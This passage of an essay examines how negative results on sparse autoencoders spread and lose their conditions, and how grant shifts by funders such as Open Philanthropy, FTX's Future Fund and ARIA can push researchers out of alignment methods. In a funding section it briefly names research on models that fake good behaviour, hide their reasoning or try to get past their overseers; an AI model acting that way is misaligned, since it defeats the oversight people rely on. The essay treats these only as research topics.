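*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested steering, which means pushing a model's output towards a concept, for instance so that it brings up baseball whatever the question. To do this with an SAE, researchers find the feature for baseball and add its pattern to the model's activations as it writes. *AxBench* used 500 concepts for each of four settings, all in Gemma 2 models. A language model then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: including the concept, following the user's instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a reply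 with 2, 2 and 1 points scores 1.5, and a reply with a zero on any criterion scores zero.

| Method | Detecting a concept (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its automatic description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
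| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

Difference in means is a very simple method that averages the activations for texts with the concept and subtracts the average for texts without it. It beat SAEs at both tasks. For steering, asking the model to mention the concept worked far better than either method. But linear probes, the baseline that beat SAEs in the DeepMind post, were worse than SAEs at steering.

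The last two rows of the table differ only in how Wu and colleagues chose the SAE feature. In the original comparison, they used short descriptions of each feature written by another language model. When they used labelled examples instead, detection improved from 0.695 to 0.917. They attribute the poor performance of SAEs at least partly to the limits of those descriptions.

Later work took up that caveat, including *SAEs Are Good for Steering — If You Select the Right Features* (May 2025). A year later, in *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published what they call a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They matched SAE features to the tags, such as "baseball", that users had given posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. On several of the forums, SAEs with features chosen this way steered about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, although they still did worse than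 prompting.

The rebuttal is weaker than it looks. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags and compared them with AxBench's published LoRA score, which came from different concepts. Those concepts were probably harder, since prompting also did better on the new ones. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that their features were now nearly as good as prompting at getting the concept into the text, so easier concepts can't explain the whole improvement. That seems fair, and the rebuttal at least shows that AxBench's SAE score partly reflected bad descriptions.

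Two other studies examined how researchers evaluate SAEs. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on language models with random weights, which had therefore learned little or nothing. In many settings, these SAEs scored about as well on the usual measures of interpretability and accuracy as SAEs for properly trained models. In 2023, an Anthropic team ran a version of this test on a small model and found that the features were much less interpretable with random weights, so the 2025 result may depend on the model or the scoring. If that result holds, a high score is poor evidence that an SAE has found anything the model uses.

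*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tested four kinds of SAE on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of them active at a time. Some features were common and most were rare, as in real models. All four kinds reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activations, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, which fixes the number of active features for each input, recovered 43%. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none. Summarising these results as "SAEs recover 9% of features" leaves out TopK, which performed best.

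Korznikov and colleagues also trained SAEs on real models while holding parts of them at or near random values. These versions scored close to normal SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing facts (0.73 against 0.72). The version behind the most striking of these scores was only partly random. Each of its patterns had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point, but could still reach a similarity of 0.6 with a learned pattern unrelated to that starting point, which leaves considerable room for learning. When the patterns couldn't move at all, the score for editing facts dropped to around 0.6. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm".

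Peng, Movva and colleagues try to reconcile the good and bad results in *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a paper for the ICML 2026 machine learning conference. They argue that SAEs may be less effective for acting on concepts people already know, such as harmful intent, but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. This fits the DeepMind experience, where SAEs did worse at detection but found the question marks. The distinction doesn't fully resolve the conflict, because Kantamneni and colleagues also used SAEs to find flaws in datasets and then got similar results with simpler methods. The test by Korznikov and colleagues also raises doubts about using SAEs for discovery, since they mostly missed the rare features, and unknown concepts may well be rare.

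### Why bad results arrive together

AxBench and the study of random models appeared in January 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues' paper in February, and the DeepMind post in March. To someone following the field, SAEs must have seemed to fail within a few weeks, although nothing about them had changed.

Publication bias can produce this pattern. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 teams each test a popular method on a different task and it helps on 6 of them. All 6 successful teams publish, but only 2 of the other 14 do, because most teams with a failure assume that they made a mistake or that nobody will be interested. Readers see 6 successes in 8 published results, a rate of 75%. Then a respected team among the remaining 12 publishes its failure, and the other 11 realise that their results are publishable too. Over the next few months, readers see 12 failures in a row. Opinion swings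 from enthusiasm to despair, although the method's success rate across all 20 tasks was 30% from the start.

Researchers have measured the first half of this process in other fields. Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits followed 221 survey experiments in the social sciences and reported in 2014 that strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, mainly because researchers never wrote up the null results.

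For SAEs there are only anecdotes. In the thread where Marks replied, another commenter described experiments from the 2023 MATS fellowship, when SAEs were just becoming known. Linear probes had been great for classification, and the difference between class averages had worked very well for both classification and steering. AxBench found something close to this about two years later. The fellowship results were published only as one figure in a longer paper, and the commenter thought the results deserved their own paper. Marks admitted to leaving his views on good applications in "cranky google doc comments and slack messages". Even the DeepMind post consists of pieces that the team didn't think suitable for a paper.

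The timing could also have a more innocent explanation. Gemma Scope came out in August 2024, and before that few outside groups had good SAEs for a capable model. Experiments take months, so one would expect a batch of results in early 2025 even if nobody had held anything back. AxBench, Kantamneni and colleagues, and the DeepMind team all used Gemma Scope, so a flaw in it could have affected all three. Nobody seems to have counted unpublished SAE results from 2023 and 2024, so we can't tell how much suppression contributed.

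### How a result loses its conditions

The full DeepMind result is that in one layer of one Gemma 2 model, probes on features from particular SAEs were worse than dense probes at recognising harmful intent under unfamiliar jailbreaks. People won't repeat all of that in conversation. A citation in a paper has room for perhaps five words, and people often see only the title in a feed or a reference list. After two or three retellings, "loses to a baseline on this task" could easily become "does not work".

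Some of the steps can be seen in published papers. Korznikov and colleagues cite the DeepMind post and AxBench to say that SAEs "underperform on downstream applications". This statement leaves out the harmful prompts, the Gemma models and the problem with automatic descriptions. Their abstract then says that a growing number of negative results casts doubt on whether SAEs recover meaningful features. This claim concerns what SAEs find inside a model, whereas AxBench and the DeepMind post mainly measured whether SAEs were useful. Each step is a fair summary of the one before, but somebody who reads only the abstract cannot reconstruct the original result.

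Even specialists who set out to check a result can get its details wrong. AxBench's subtitle is *Steering LLMs? Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*. Jørgensen and Hansen quote the second half as the paper's conclusion, adding that it applies to steering. Even for steering, this is too broad, since linear probes and several other simple methods steered worse than SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen also write that AxBench used one steering strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing the strength separately for every concept.

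Some claims in favour of SAEs are also exaggerated. The rebuttal's subtitle is *Actually, Sparse Autoencoders Can Outperform Simple Baselines*, but prompting, the simplest baseline, still outperformed them. The paper's description of SAE performance relative to LoRA changes from "close to on par" in the abstract to "on par" in the conclusion.

Heap and colleagues' study of random models, by contrast, became more precise. Korznikov and colleagues still cite it under an earlier title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, which makes it sound as if SAEs find meaning in noise. The current title says that automated metrics fail to tell trained models from random ones. Heap and colleagues now recommend treating the usual scores as "useful but insufficient" and routinely comparing them with scores from random models.

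These distortions are fairly mild, and none of these papers claims that SAEs don't work. If that cruder claim had much influence, it was probably in conversations, hiring decisions and grant reviews, which leave little public record.

### A correction that was probably due

The strongly worded title may have done some good. People had put a great deal of work into SAEs before anyone had shown that SAEs beat simpler methods at something useful. Smith and colleagues say that the large investment made most sense when SAEs seemed likely to transform the rest of interpretability, which they no longer expected. A post called "Linear probes beat SAEs on one task in Gemma 2" would have described the experiment more accurately, but it would have left out the team's view that the field should put less into SAEs.

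LessWrong's curators chose this post to promote to more readers. The curator, commenting in the same thread as Marks, praised the authors for reporting negative results and for seeming "pretty well-calibrated about the extent of the update", so at least some readers read past the title.

It can also be right to generalise from a few tasks to a whole method. Smith and colleagues argue that if SAEs were a big step forward, it shouldn't be so hard to find a task where they win. As an invented example, suppose SAEs beat good baselines on either 40% of useful tasks or only 10%, and that both possibilities seem equally likely at first. The chance of four independent losses is 0.6⁴, or 13%, in the first case and 0.9⁴, or 66%, in the second. After four losses, the probability that the 10% figure is the right one rises to about 84%, or somewhat less if the studies overlap. The reader should become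 more pessimistic either way, but even at 10% SAEs would win on one task in ten, which could be enough to justify a few people continuing to work on them.

Marks argued that when a method that doesn't look inside the model beats an SAE, people should mainly lower their estimate of interpretability as a whole. If he is right, some researchers who blamed SAEs and moved to other interpretability methods drew too narrow a conclusion.

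### What might limit the distortion

The easiest remedy is a title that states the result's scope. In a 2019 psychology paper, Jasmine DeJesus and colleagues reported that readers judged findings more important when a summary stated them as general truths than when it described what happened in a particular study. That experiment measured impressions, though, and nobody seems to have tested whether narrower titles change what researchers work on. Authors also have a reason to resist narrower titles, which will probably attract fewer readers.

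Registered reports deal with publication bias more directly. A journal reviews the question and the method before the researchers have any results, and promises to publish whatever they find. In 2021, Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. Of the ordinary papers, 96% confirmed their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of the registered reports. Some of that gap may exist because researchers choose the format for riskier ideas, but this is unlikely to explain all of it.

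The format would need some changes for work like this, because anybody with the right hardware can train a few probes over a weekend, look at the results and then register only the experiments that worked. Psychologists usually can't collect their data in secret before registering a study. The greater benefit might be that researchers would argue about what a result would mean before anyone had it. If the DeepMind team had published its plan, Marks could have objected beforehand that even a perfect SAE might lose, and the team could have added a test in which people select the features. He would then have had less reason to dispute the result.

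A method's proponents and critics can also test it jointly, after agreeing on the experiment and on their predictions. In the best-known recent example, published in 2025, the Cogitate Consortium tested two rival theories of consciousness on 256 people. Supporters of both theories had helped to design the test. Each theory conflicted with some of the results, but neither camp abandoned its position. Joint tests evidently don't end disputes, but they make it harder to dismiss a bad result by saying that the other side ran the experiment badly.

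Proponents of SAEs contributed to the studies that found against them. Kantamneni and colleagues included people who had built SAEs and wanted them to succeed, which makes their negative result more convincing. Wu and colleagues thank Neel Nanda, whose team built Gemma Scope, for suggestions on how to select SAE features. His suggestions probably led to the SAE variant that chose features using labelled examples. That variant was much better at detection but no better at steering, so the finding that SAEs steer badly had held up against at least one proponent's attempt to improve them before the paper came out.

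## How can moving grant money turn a lower priority into an exit?

After the results of early 2025, a grantmaker could reasonably have decided that SAEs deserved somewhat less money. But a small cut is hard to make when only a few groups work on a method. Funders usually rank proposals and fund them from the top down until the budget runs out. Suppose a funder can afford 20 proposals, and a bad result moves a method's only proposal from 18th place to 22nd. The method then gets nothing from that funder, even though the funder's opinion of it has hardly changed.

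Grants also end by themselves, so a method can lose its funding without anyone deciding to close it down. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) offered project grants that would typically last between six months and two years. If 12 groups working on a method hold two-year grants with evenly spaced end dates and their funder stops renewing them, six groups lose their funding in the first year and the other six in the second. If new experiments make the method look better after 18 months, nine of the 12 groups will already have lost their grants.

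### How a 30% cut can close a group

Here is an invented annual budget for a group of three researchers, in thousands of dollars, before and after a funder cuts its grant by 30%.

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | 600 | 420 |
| Office, accounting and legal costs | 90 | 90 |
| Computing | 90 | 90 |
| Left for salaries | 420 | 240 |
| Researchers, at 140 each | 3 | 1.7 |

The group can't quickly shrink its lease or its accounting bill, so a 30% cut in income forces a 43% cut in staff. If the work needs at least two full-time people, the group has to close, and the method loses three researchers because a funder wanted to spend 30% less on it. Two people could stay if they took a 14% pay cut or managed with half the computing. But they would have to agree to this before the money ran out, while other employers were offering them jobs.

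Larger organisations can survive a cut more easily. One with ten times the budget and 30 researchers would keep 17 of them after the same percentage cut, which is painful but workable. How a funder spreads a cut also matters. If it takes 30% from each of ten groups like the one in the table, all ten may close. Ending three of the grants and renewing the other seven in full would save the same $1.8 million and keep 21 of the 30 researchers.

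When a large funder withdraws from a method, other funders may withdraw too. A small funder without a specialist in the method may assume the withdrawal reflects expert judgement, even if the large funder was only reacting to a published paper. The small funder may also not want to be the only backer of a method that fails.

Researchers rewrite their plans to fit the next call for proposals. Some change direction, but others relabel nearly the same experiments, so the method seems to lose more people than it does.

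### What the largest funder asked for in 2025

Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, expected to spend about $40 million over five months on its 2025 call. The call listed 21 research areas, with stars on eight favourites and daggers on three for which the funder would have a high bar. The funder encouraged applicants choosing between areas to avoid those marked with a dagger and ideally pick a starred one. Applications began with a 300-word expression of interest, so moving to a favoured topic took very little work at first.

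Four of the favourites were ways of attacking safety measures or making them withstand attack, including control evaluations, which test whether a model deliberately trying to cause harm could get past its overseers. Two others concerned models that fake good behaviour or hide their reasoning. The remaining two were estimating very rare misbehaviour and making practical use of a model's internals. Daggers marked more transparent model designs, conceptual work on AI risk, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

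Debate had no heading of its own and appeared mainly as a method for control evaluations to test. No heading named formal verification, which tries to prove mathematically that a system meets a specification, or value learning, in which a system infers what people want. The funder expected to support some work outside the list but gave priority to proposals within it.

In the guide accompanying the call, Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025), grantmakers called SAEs and their descendants "a significant breakthrough" and then described their defects. They wanted proposals that tackled those defects and preferred substantially different techniques to small modifications of SAEs. In the main call, Open Philanthropy described SAEs as the most widely studied way of finding features and asked researchers to diversify beyond them.

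This looks like an attempt to correct crowding. The grantmakers said they didn't want too much attention on a small part of the research landscape. The call opened in February 2025, before the DeepMind team published its negative results in March, so those results can't explain the preference. Earlier negative findings about SAEs may also have contributed, because the guide cites a study in which steering with SAE features reduced bias no better than prompting did.

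SAE researchers also had other ways to apply. The guide's example projects include training probes on SAE activations, listed under activation monitoring, and using SAEs in training models to resist attacks on their internal states. Someone who had spent two years on SAEs could have proposed either project without learning a new method.

No public document shows that a funder stopped supporting SAE work because of the 2025 results. A funder could have done so by declining renewals, which outsiders would have trouble noticing. Even the yearly survey behind *Methodology* does not compile public funding figures. Without a breakdown of grants by method, one can't tell whether funding for SAEs fell or just grew more slowly than other funding.

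The call describes its ranking as biased towards areas the grant evaluators knew, and not as a list of objectively the most important directions. For all three dagger topics, the guide adds that "we may lack the expertise to distinguish useful proposals from off-target proposals". A smaller funder would therefore be wrong to read a dagger as an expert's verdict against a method, since it partly reflected a shortage of experts.

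Coefficient Giving doesn't seem to have published a successor to the whole call in 2026, although MATS's *Coefficient Giving*, which describes a fellowship stream with the funder's technical safety team, mentions drafting a section of a future one. The funder's clearest recent change of priority is outside alignment. Its *Request for Proposals* for AI tools that help with forecasting stopped taking applications on 7 February 2026. Eighteen days later, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down its Forecasting Fund. It promised to keep evaluating the proposals it had received but expected to fund fewer than it had announced, so applicants' odds got worse even though their proposals hadn't changed.

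### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

Shifts in funding are hard to judge mainly because funders usually move money for a reason, which may be a good one. In November 2022, the collapse of the FTX Future Fund removed a large amount of money for a reason unrelated to research. The Future Fund was a charitable fund backed by the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and AI safety was among its main areas. It launched in February 2022 and by September had committed around $160 million across all its areas. On 10 November, its staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

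Open Philanthropy invited applications from grantees who had lost funding. But it also paused most new commitments in AI, biosecurity and related areas while it decided how much to raise its funding bar, since less money was now available for the same projects. It lifted the pause in January 2023 and kept a higher bar. The loss of one funder had made another stricter within days, although neither had learned anything new about any alignment method.

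Even groups that had already received their money were affected, because a bankruptcy court can sometimes reclaim recent payments. The Alignment Research Center, which works on the theory of alignment, announced that it would return a $1.25 million FTX grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Its research continued, and estimating rare misbehaviour, one of the eight favourites in the 2025 call, builds on a paper by two of the centre's researchers.

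We can't infer from one group with other supporters what happened to groups without them. A careful study would compare methods that depended heavily on FTX with similar methods that didn't, and count how many people were still working on each two years later. Nobody seems to have done this, even though the collapse comes closer to an experiment than anything else in the field's history. The collapse shows that a funding shock can spread between funders, but we can only guess whether it ended work on any particular method.

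### Agent foundations after MIRI

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what goals, beliefs and decisions are for an ideal reasoner, in the hope of understanding very capable AI. For most of its history, the field was based mainly at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research, and by mid-2024 it had parted ways with its agent foundations team.

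MIRI's leaders said they made the change because alignment research was extremely unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. They were equally pessimistic about everyone else's methods, and they hadn't run an experiment showing that agent foundations didn't work. Lack of money is an unlikely cause, because MIRI had received cryptocurrency worth roughly $20 million in 2021 and held no public fundraiser between 2019 and 2025.

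After leaving, the researchers had to look for money elsewhere, and the largest funder wasn't eager to support their work. Its 2025 call marked research on the nature of agency with a dagger, as conceptual work. According to the guide, this kind of research appealed to people more than its tractability justified, and progress had been extremely difficult and disconnected from real AI systems. The guide stated a preference for proposals with some connection to experiments.

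Open Philanthropy had already expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research when it made its first large grant to the institute in 2016, so the dates don't support the idea that MIRI's departure persuaded the funder to lose interest. Its high bar in 2025 seems to reflect this old opinion, which people could reasonably hold after two decades without much usable output.

A method that one funder finds too abstract may suit another with a different problem to solve. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) lists 22 theory grants on its *Safeguarded AI* page. Most are for the mathematics of modelling and verification, but one supports Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", a project in the agent foundations tradition that MIRI used to support. ARIA chose these projects because it needed formal languages for describing the world and proving things about AI systems.

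No one has published a count of the people working on agent foundations before and after 2024. The documents show that the method lost its main institution and faced a high bar at its largest potential funder, but not how many people stopped working on it or how many of those would have continued with a grant.

### What ARIA cut

ARIA has itself changed direction and explained its decisions in unusual detail. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began with three parts. The first would build mathematical tools for describing systems and checking proofs about them. The second would train AI to use those tools, and the third would test the result in areas such as energy networks and clinical trials.

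For the second part, ARIA (2025) planned to award an £18 million grant to one organisation, with applications due on 1 October 2025. It had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to the archive on ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page for its cybersecurity call. Then it cancelled the competition without choosing a winner.

David Dalrymple, who ran the programme, gave his reasons in an ARIA interview, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). General-purpose AI models had improved faster than he expected, and he now thought that many of the abilities the £18 million would have bought would soon arrive anyway. He told colleagues he would probably select nobody. ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", and the chief executive agreed during a call soon afterwards.

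ARIA later dropped the planned second round of the third part as well. Existing projects could run to their scheduled end, and a few that had made exceptional progress might get extensions. On its *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA again attributed the decision to AI progress, which it said had disproved the programme's hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The agency moved its applications work towards cybersecurity.

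Dalrymple has since become an adviser to the programme, and Nora Ammann now directs it. Ammann writes in her May 2026 programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, that the £18 million went to the mathematical tools. A second reason she gives for the change is that the programme had hoped for an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through verified "gatekeeper" systems, and this had become less likely.

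ARIA cut two planned competitions and one of its aims, but it kept the £18 million within the programme and didn't report that verification had failed. That sum is about 30% of the programme's budget. Moving the same share closed the invented group above, but ARIA doesn't mention any existing project that closed as a result. The teams that had spent months on proposals for the £18 million grant probably lost the most.

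The case gives little support to the idea that funding pressures amplified the abandonment. The stated reasons concern developments outside the programme, and ARIA put more money into the part it still believed in. One could still worry about the speed of the decision. A handful of people ended an £18 million competition after a couple of conversations, and Dalrymple said it hadn't occurred to him beforehand that this was possible. There was no second panel to challenge the group's view of what general models would soon be able to do if that view was wrong.

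### The price of bringing people back

A funder might decide that people left a method too quickly and want some of them to return. The best evidence on what this might cost comes from *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), a study of how biomedical scientists responded when the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) set money aside for particular topics.

These competitions typically offered $2–3 million of NIH money for research on a fairly narrow subject, such as brain tumours in children. Myers measured how similar each subject was to a scientist's earlier publications and looked at who applied. The amount on offer when scientists enter competitions far from their usual work shows roughly how much they value what they give up by entering. He also allowed for the number of rivals, since a large sum is less attractive when many scientists apply for it.

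Similarity to a scientist's previous work affected which grants they applied for far more than money did. The American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on the chance of applying as being at the 80th percentile. A funder had to offer about four times as much expected funding to get a scientist to move one standard deviation further from their previous work. The abstract of an early draft, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the amount needed as an extra $1 million a year and describes the change as "qualitatively small".

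In the paper's online appendix, Myers illustrates such a change with a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. A dengue vaccine trial in monkeys would be a very close next project, and a DNA vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be an average one. The scientist would need the fourfold increase to be as willing to do the second as the first. Most outsiders would say the scientist was still doing the same job.

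A single grant doesn't permanently change a scientist's direction either. Myers (2019), in *Scientist led or mission oriented*, compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. Winners published more, and their papers moved closer to the NIH's chosen topic, but both effects faded after four to five years. He also estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million in return for changing direction by 30%, more than any of the NIH's common grants provides.

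If researchers dislike changing direction as much as these findings suggest, they should be reluctant to leave a method as well as to return to one. A modest shift in a funder's preferences should then move few of them, and many should stay with an unfashionable method for as long as somebody pays them. But Myers studied people who could choose between topics, and a researcher whose only grant has ended can't choose to stay. A funder may therefore be able to cause an exit cheaply but have to spend a lot to reverse it.

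Switching topics is probably easier in alignment than in biomedicine. A piece of biomedical equipment routinely costs over $100,000, while somebody who moves from SAEs to probes can use the same models and much of the same code. Alignment researchers are also often young and have less invested in a speciality. But a mathematician who works on agent foundations and considers moving to jailbreaks may be closer to Myers's virologist. Nobody has measured how hard it is to switch topics in alignment, so the fourfold figure is more a warning than an estimate.

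A funder may also be able to offer four times as much without increasing the size of the grant. Myers's figure refers to expected funding, which is the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of getting it. If researchers think they have a 20% chance of winning $600,000, a funder who approaches them directly and convinces them their chance is 80% has quadrupled the expected amount. This calculation assumes that researchers care only about the average outcome. Most people dislike risk, so the more certain grant should be even more attractive than the calculation suggests.

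Myers found that the scientists who pursued the targeted grants tended to be more productive, which may more than offset the extra cost. A funder who wants to revive a method would therefore pay more, but might get more productive researchers.

### Money that moves the other way

Some funders look for work that others have left. The NIH's staff told Myers that they often used targeted competitions to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. According to MATS, part of the technical safety team's job at Coefficient Giving is to pitch potential grantees on important neglected work. If a method's decline makes it neglected enough, funders could return some money to it for the same reason they moved money away. They can do this only if they notice the decline and still know somebody who could do the work.

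The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project gives researchers another place to apply if a different panel rejects their method. It launched in July 2025 with £15 million and had about £27 million by February 2026. Its agenda includes interpretability, complexity theory, game theory and learning theory, so it can support mathematical work that struggles to get funding elsewhere. It isn't fully independent of the other decision-makers, since ARIA, Anthropic and later OpenAI joined as partners, but its own experts assess the proposals.

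Private investors have also put a lot of money into interpretability. Goodfire sells tools for understanding and changing models, and has used SAEs in those tools. The company raised $50 million in April 2025, the month after the DeepMind post, and another $150 million in February 2026. People who knew how to train SAEs could still find well-paid jobs, whatever grantmakers thought of the method.

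Private investment and corporate grants come with their own priorities. Investors want products that customers will buy, and a company can quickly drop SAEs if something else sells better. Corporate grants depend on the company's plans, as recipients of OpenAI's Superalignment grants found when OpenAI dissolved the team behind them. Agent foundations has no product to sell, so private investment doesn't help it. These sources of funding give the most support to methods that already have commercial uses and so need it least.

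### Tapered grants and maintenance grants

A funder that has lost confidence in a small group's method can end its support gradually by guaranteeing one final year in full, with early notice that no renewal will follow. The group could then finish its experiments, publish its code and apply elsewhere while it still had three people. This would be better than paying 100% this year, 70% next year and 40% the year after, because the group in the table closed in the 70% year. If the funder supports several groups, it can gradually reduce their number and keep each remaining group at a workable size. ARIA did something similar when it let its existing application projects run to their scheduled end and considered extensions for the best ones.

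A maintenance grant pays one person to keep a method's code working, test it on each new generation of models against the best simple baseline, and publish the results. Each grant would cost $200,000 a year, with $140,000 for the researcher and $60,000 for computing and other expenses. Twenty such grants would cost $4 million a year, or about 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2025. If a method started to work, the funder would find out, and the researcher could train newcomers.

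The objection is that such grants protect failed work. A person whose salary depends on a method has an incentive to find hopeful signs in the latest results, and a grantmaker who knows that person will find it unpleasant to end the funding. Small grants also take up grantmakers' time, which Coefficient Giving says is scarcer than its money. Keeping 20 methods on maintenance would also occupy 20 people with rare skills, who might have done something more useful than watch over ideas that the field has mostly given up on.

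For many methods, the objection is right. SAEs don't need a maintenance grant if other researchers keep using them as a baseline, and a method should end if a cheaper one has done better at every job anyone wanted it for. The case for a maintenance grant is stronger when a method aims at something no other method attempts, its prospects depend on models that will soon change, and a rerun is cheap. Even then, the funder should name the test and the baseline before paying, have someone else check the result, and set a date after which the grant ends unless the method has passed. Agent foundations would be hard to support this way, though it might seem the most natural candidate, because nobody has agreed on a test it could pass or fail in a year.

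## What does it cost a researcher to stay with an unfashionable method?

A grant can sustain work on a method only if somebody wants the job. Whoever takes it will probably have fewer people to learn from than colleagues on a popular method, and a less obvious next employer. They will also have to keep explaining why they have stayed with the method.

Garriga-Alonso writes in *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* that people tell him SAEs don't work, "implying I should work on something else". He calls this an overcorrection. He thinks SAEs are the best attempt so far to find the concepts a language model uses, and that they need more engineering. For example, an SAE might take earlier words into account when it picks the active features.

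SAEs had not helped his own research at all, because he worked on networks small enough to analyse by hand, and he hadn't followed the excitement of 2024. His opinion of SAEs is more credible because he wasn't defending his own results, but he also had little at stake. He describes conversations, not a rejected paper or a lost job, and he gave a different reason for quitting his AI safety job.

The people who advised him may have been right that SAEs are disappointing. But whether one more person should leave also depends on how many people still work on the method, and someone who has only heard that it "doesn't work" is unlikely to know how many do.

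### Mentors, jobs, reviewers and software

The biggest loss for a newcomer is probably the chance of a mentor. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind interpretability team, had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years when he advertised for more in 2025. In *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29*, he asked applicants to spend about 12 hours on an interpretability problem of their choice. About 32 of them would get five weeks of online training, and the best eight or so would then spend 12 weeks writing a paper with him.

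Nanda was open to any topic that showed skill, but said he would be more excited by applications that matched his interests. He had become fairly pessimistic about fully reverse-engineering a model, and he called SAEs a useful tool but "easy to waste effort using" when something simpler would do. This advice is sensible and leaves room for SAEs, but only a quarter of the trainees would reach the paper-writing phase, and someone who badly wanted a place would have been wise to choose another topic.

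Other mentors may have different tastes. MATS had 100 mentors for 120 fellows in summer 2026. I looked at seven of that summer's stream descriptions, and none mentions SAEs. This is weak evidence of a decline, because most describe problems rather than tools, and none mentions linear probes either. One stream tests interpretability techniques against baselines, which would suit someone who wanted to try SAEs again. Another is on agent foundations, under Abram Demski, who used to work at MIRI. So a newcomer could still find a mentor for a kind of research that the largest funder had marked with a dagger a year earlier.

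As researchers leave a method, the number of possible collaborations falls faster than the number of people. If three quarters of a group of twenty leave, the number of possible pairs drops from 190 to ten, a loss of about 95%. Those who stay also lose most of the people who could spot a mistake in a draft.

It's harder to say anything about jobs, because nobody seems to have counted how many job advertisements in 2025 and 2026 named a particular alignment method. MATS publishes the share of its alumni who work in AI safety, but doesn't break the figure down by method. SPAR, another mentoring programme, listed 137 projects for spring 2026 under labels such as "mechanistic interpretability", which are too broad to separate SAEs from their rivals. Employers may care less about methods than researchers fear. MATS wants fellows on its empirical track to be able to design experiments on real models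 and iterate quickly, which somebody could learn by working with SAEs as well as with anything else.

Since the comparisons of early 2025, peer reviewers have had good reason to ask authors who claim that an SAE detects something to show how a well-tuned probe does on the same data. This extra work is a response to evidence about the method, so it isn't amplification. It would be unfair, though, to reject a paper about discovering unknown features because probes are better at detecting known ones. I couldn't find any published review scores by alignment method, so I don't know how often this happens.

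In a study outside alignment research, *Who moves to the methodological edge*, Koppman and Leahey (2019) found that men, scholars at top-tier universities and people whose professional identity already fitted an unconventional method were more likely to use one in published work. Perhaps people with secure positions take more risks, or perhaps reviewers are more lenient with them. An unknown researcher would be at a disadvantage in either case.

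Software also becomes outdated when few people maintain it. An SAE is trained on the activations of one model, so when the field moves to a newer model, somebody has to train new SAEs before SAE research on it can start. If many groups use SAEs, one of them will probably train them and share them. A researcher working alone has to train them or keep using an old model and hear from reviewers that the findings may be out of date. Agent foundations research hardly has this problem because it is mostly mathematics.

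### Ten weeks to produce something

A researcher with a permanent post can absorb most of these losses, but a fellow in the autumn 2026 MATS programme has only ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December. Mentors are supposed to choose projects that produce something concrete by the end, such as a paper or a set of tests. A fellow who spends two weeks repairing abandoned code for an unfashionable method loses a fifth of the programme, while a student with three years of funding would lose just over 1% of that time.

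Fellows can often keep working after the deadline. MATS says it has recently accepted about 80% of the fellows who applied for its funded extension. It also says that results on its theory track usually take longer, and it expects many of those fellows to continue refining them after the programme. But to get the extension, a fellow has to show strong potential during the main programme, which is easier with a finished experiment than with a clear account of why a problem is hard.

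MATS also expects empirical fellows to explain why their work reduces the risks from advanced AI, not just whether it will lead to a publication. This should protect researchers who have a good argument for an unpopular method. But they will usually have to make that argument themselves, while researchers using a popular method can usually cite what others have already written.

### Wentworth's argument about easy problems

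In December 2024, the alignment theorist John Wentworth argued in *The Field of AI Alignment* that pressures of this kind had shaped the whole field. He compared alignment researchers to a drunk who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because that is where he can see.

His example has two newcomers with a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows even when somebody has tampered with the sensors people would use to check. She learns why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she is making no progress, and moves to governance. Bob works on debate and gets some small but tangible results, so he continues and funders keep supporting him. Neither behaves badly, but funders can measure progress much more easily than whether it matters, so over time the field fills up with people like Bob.

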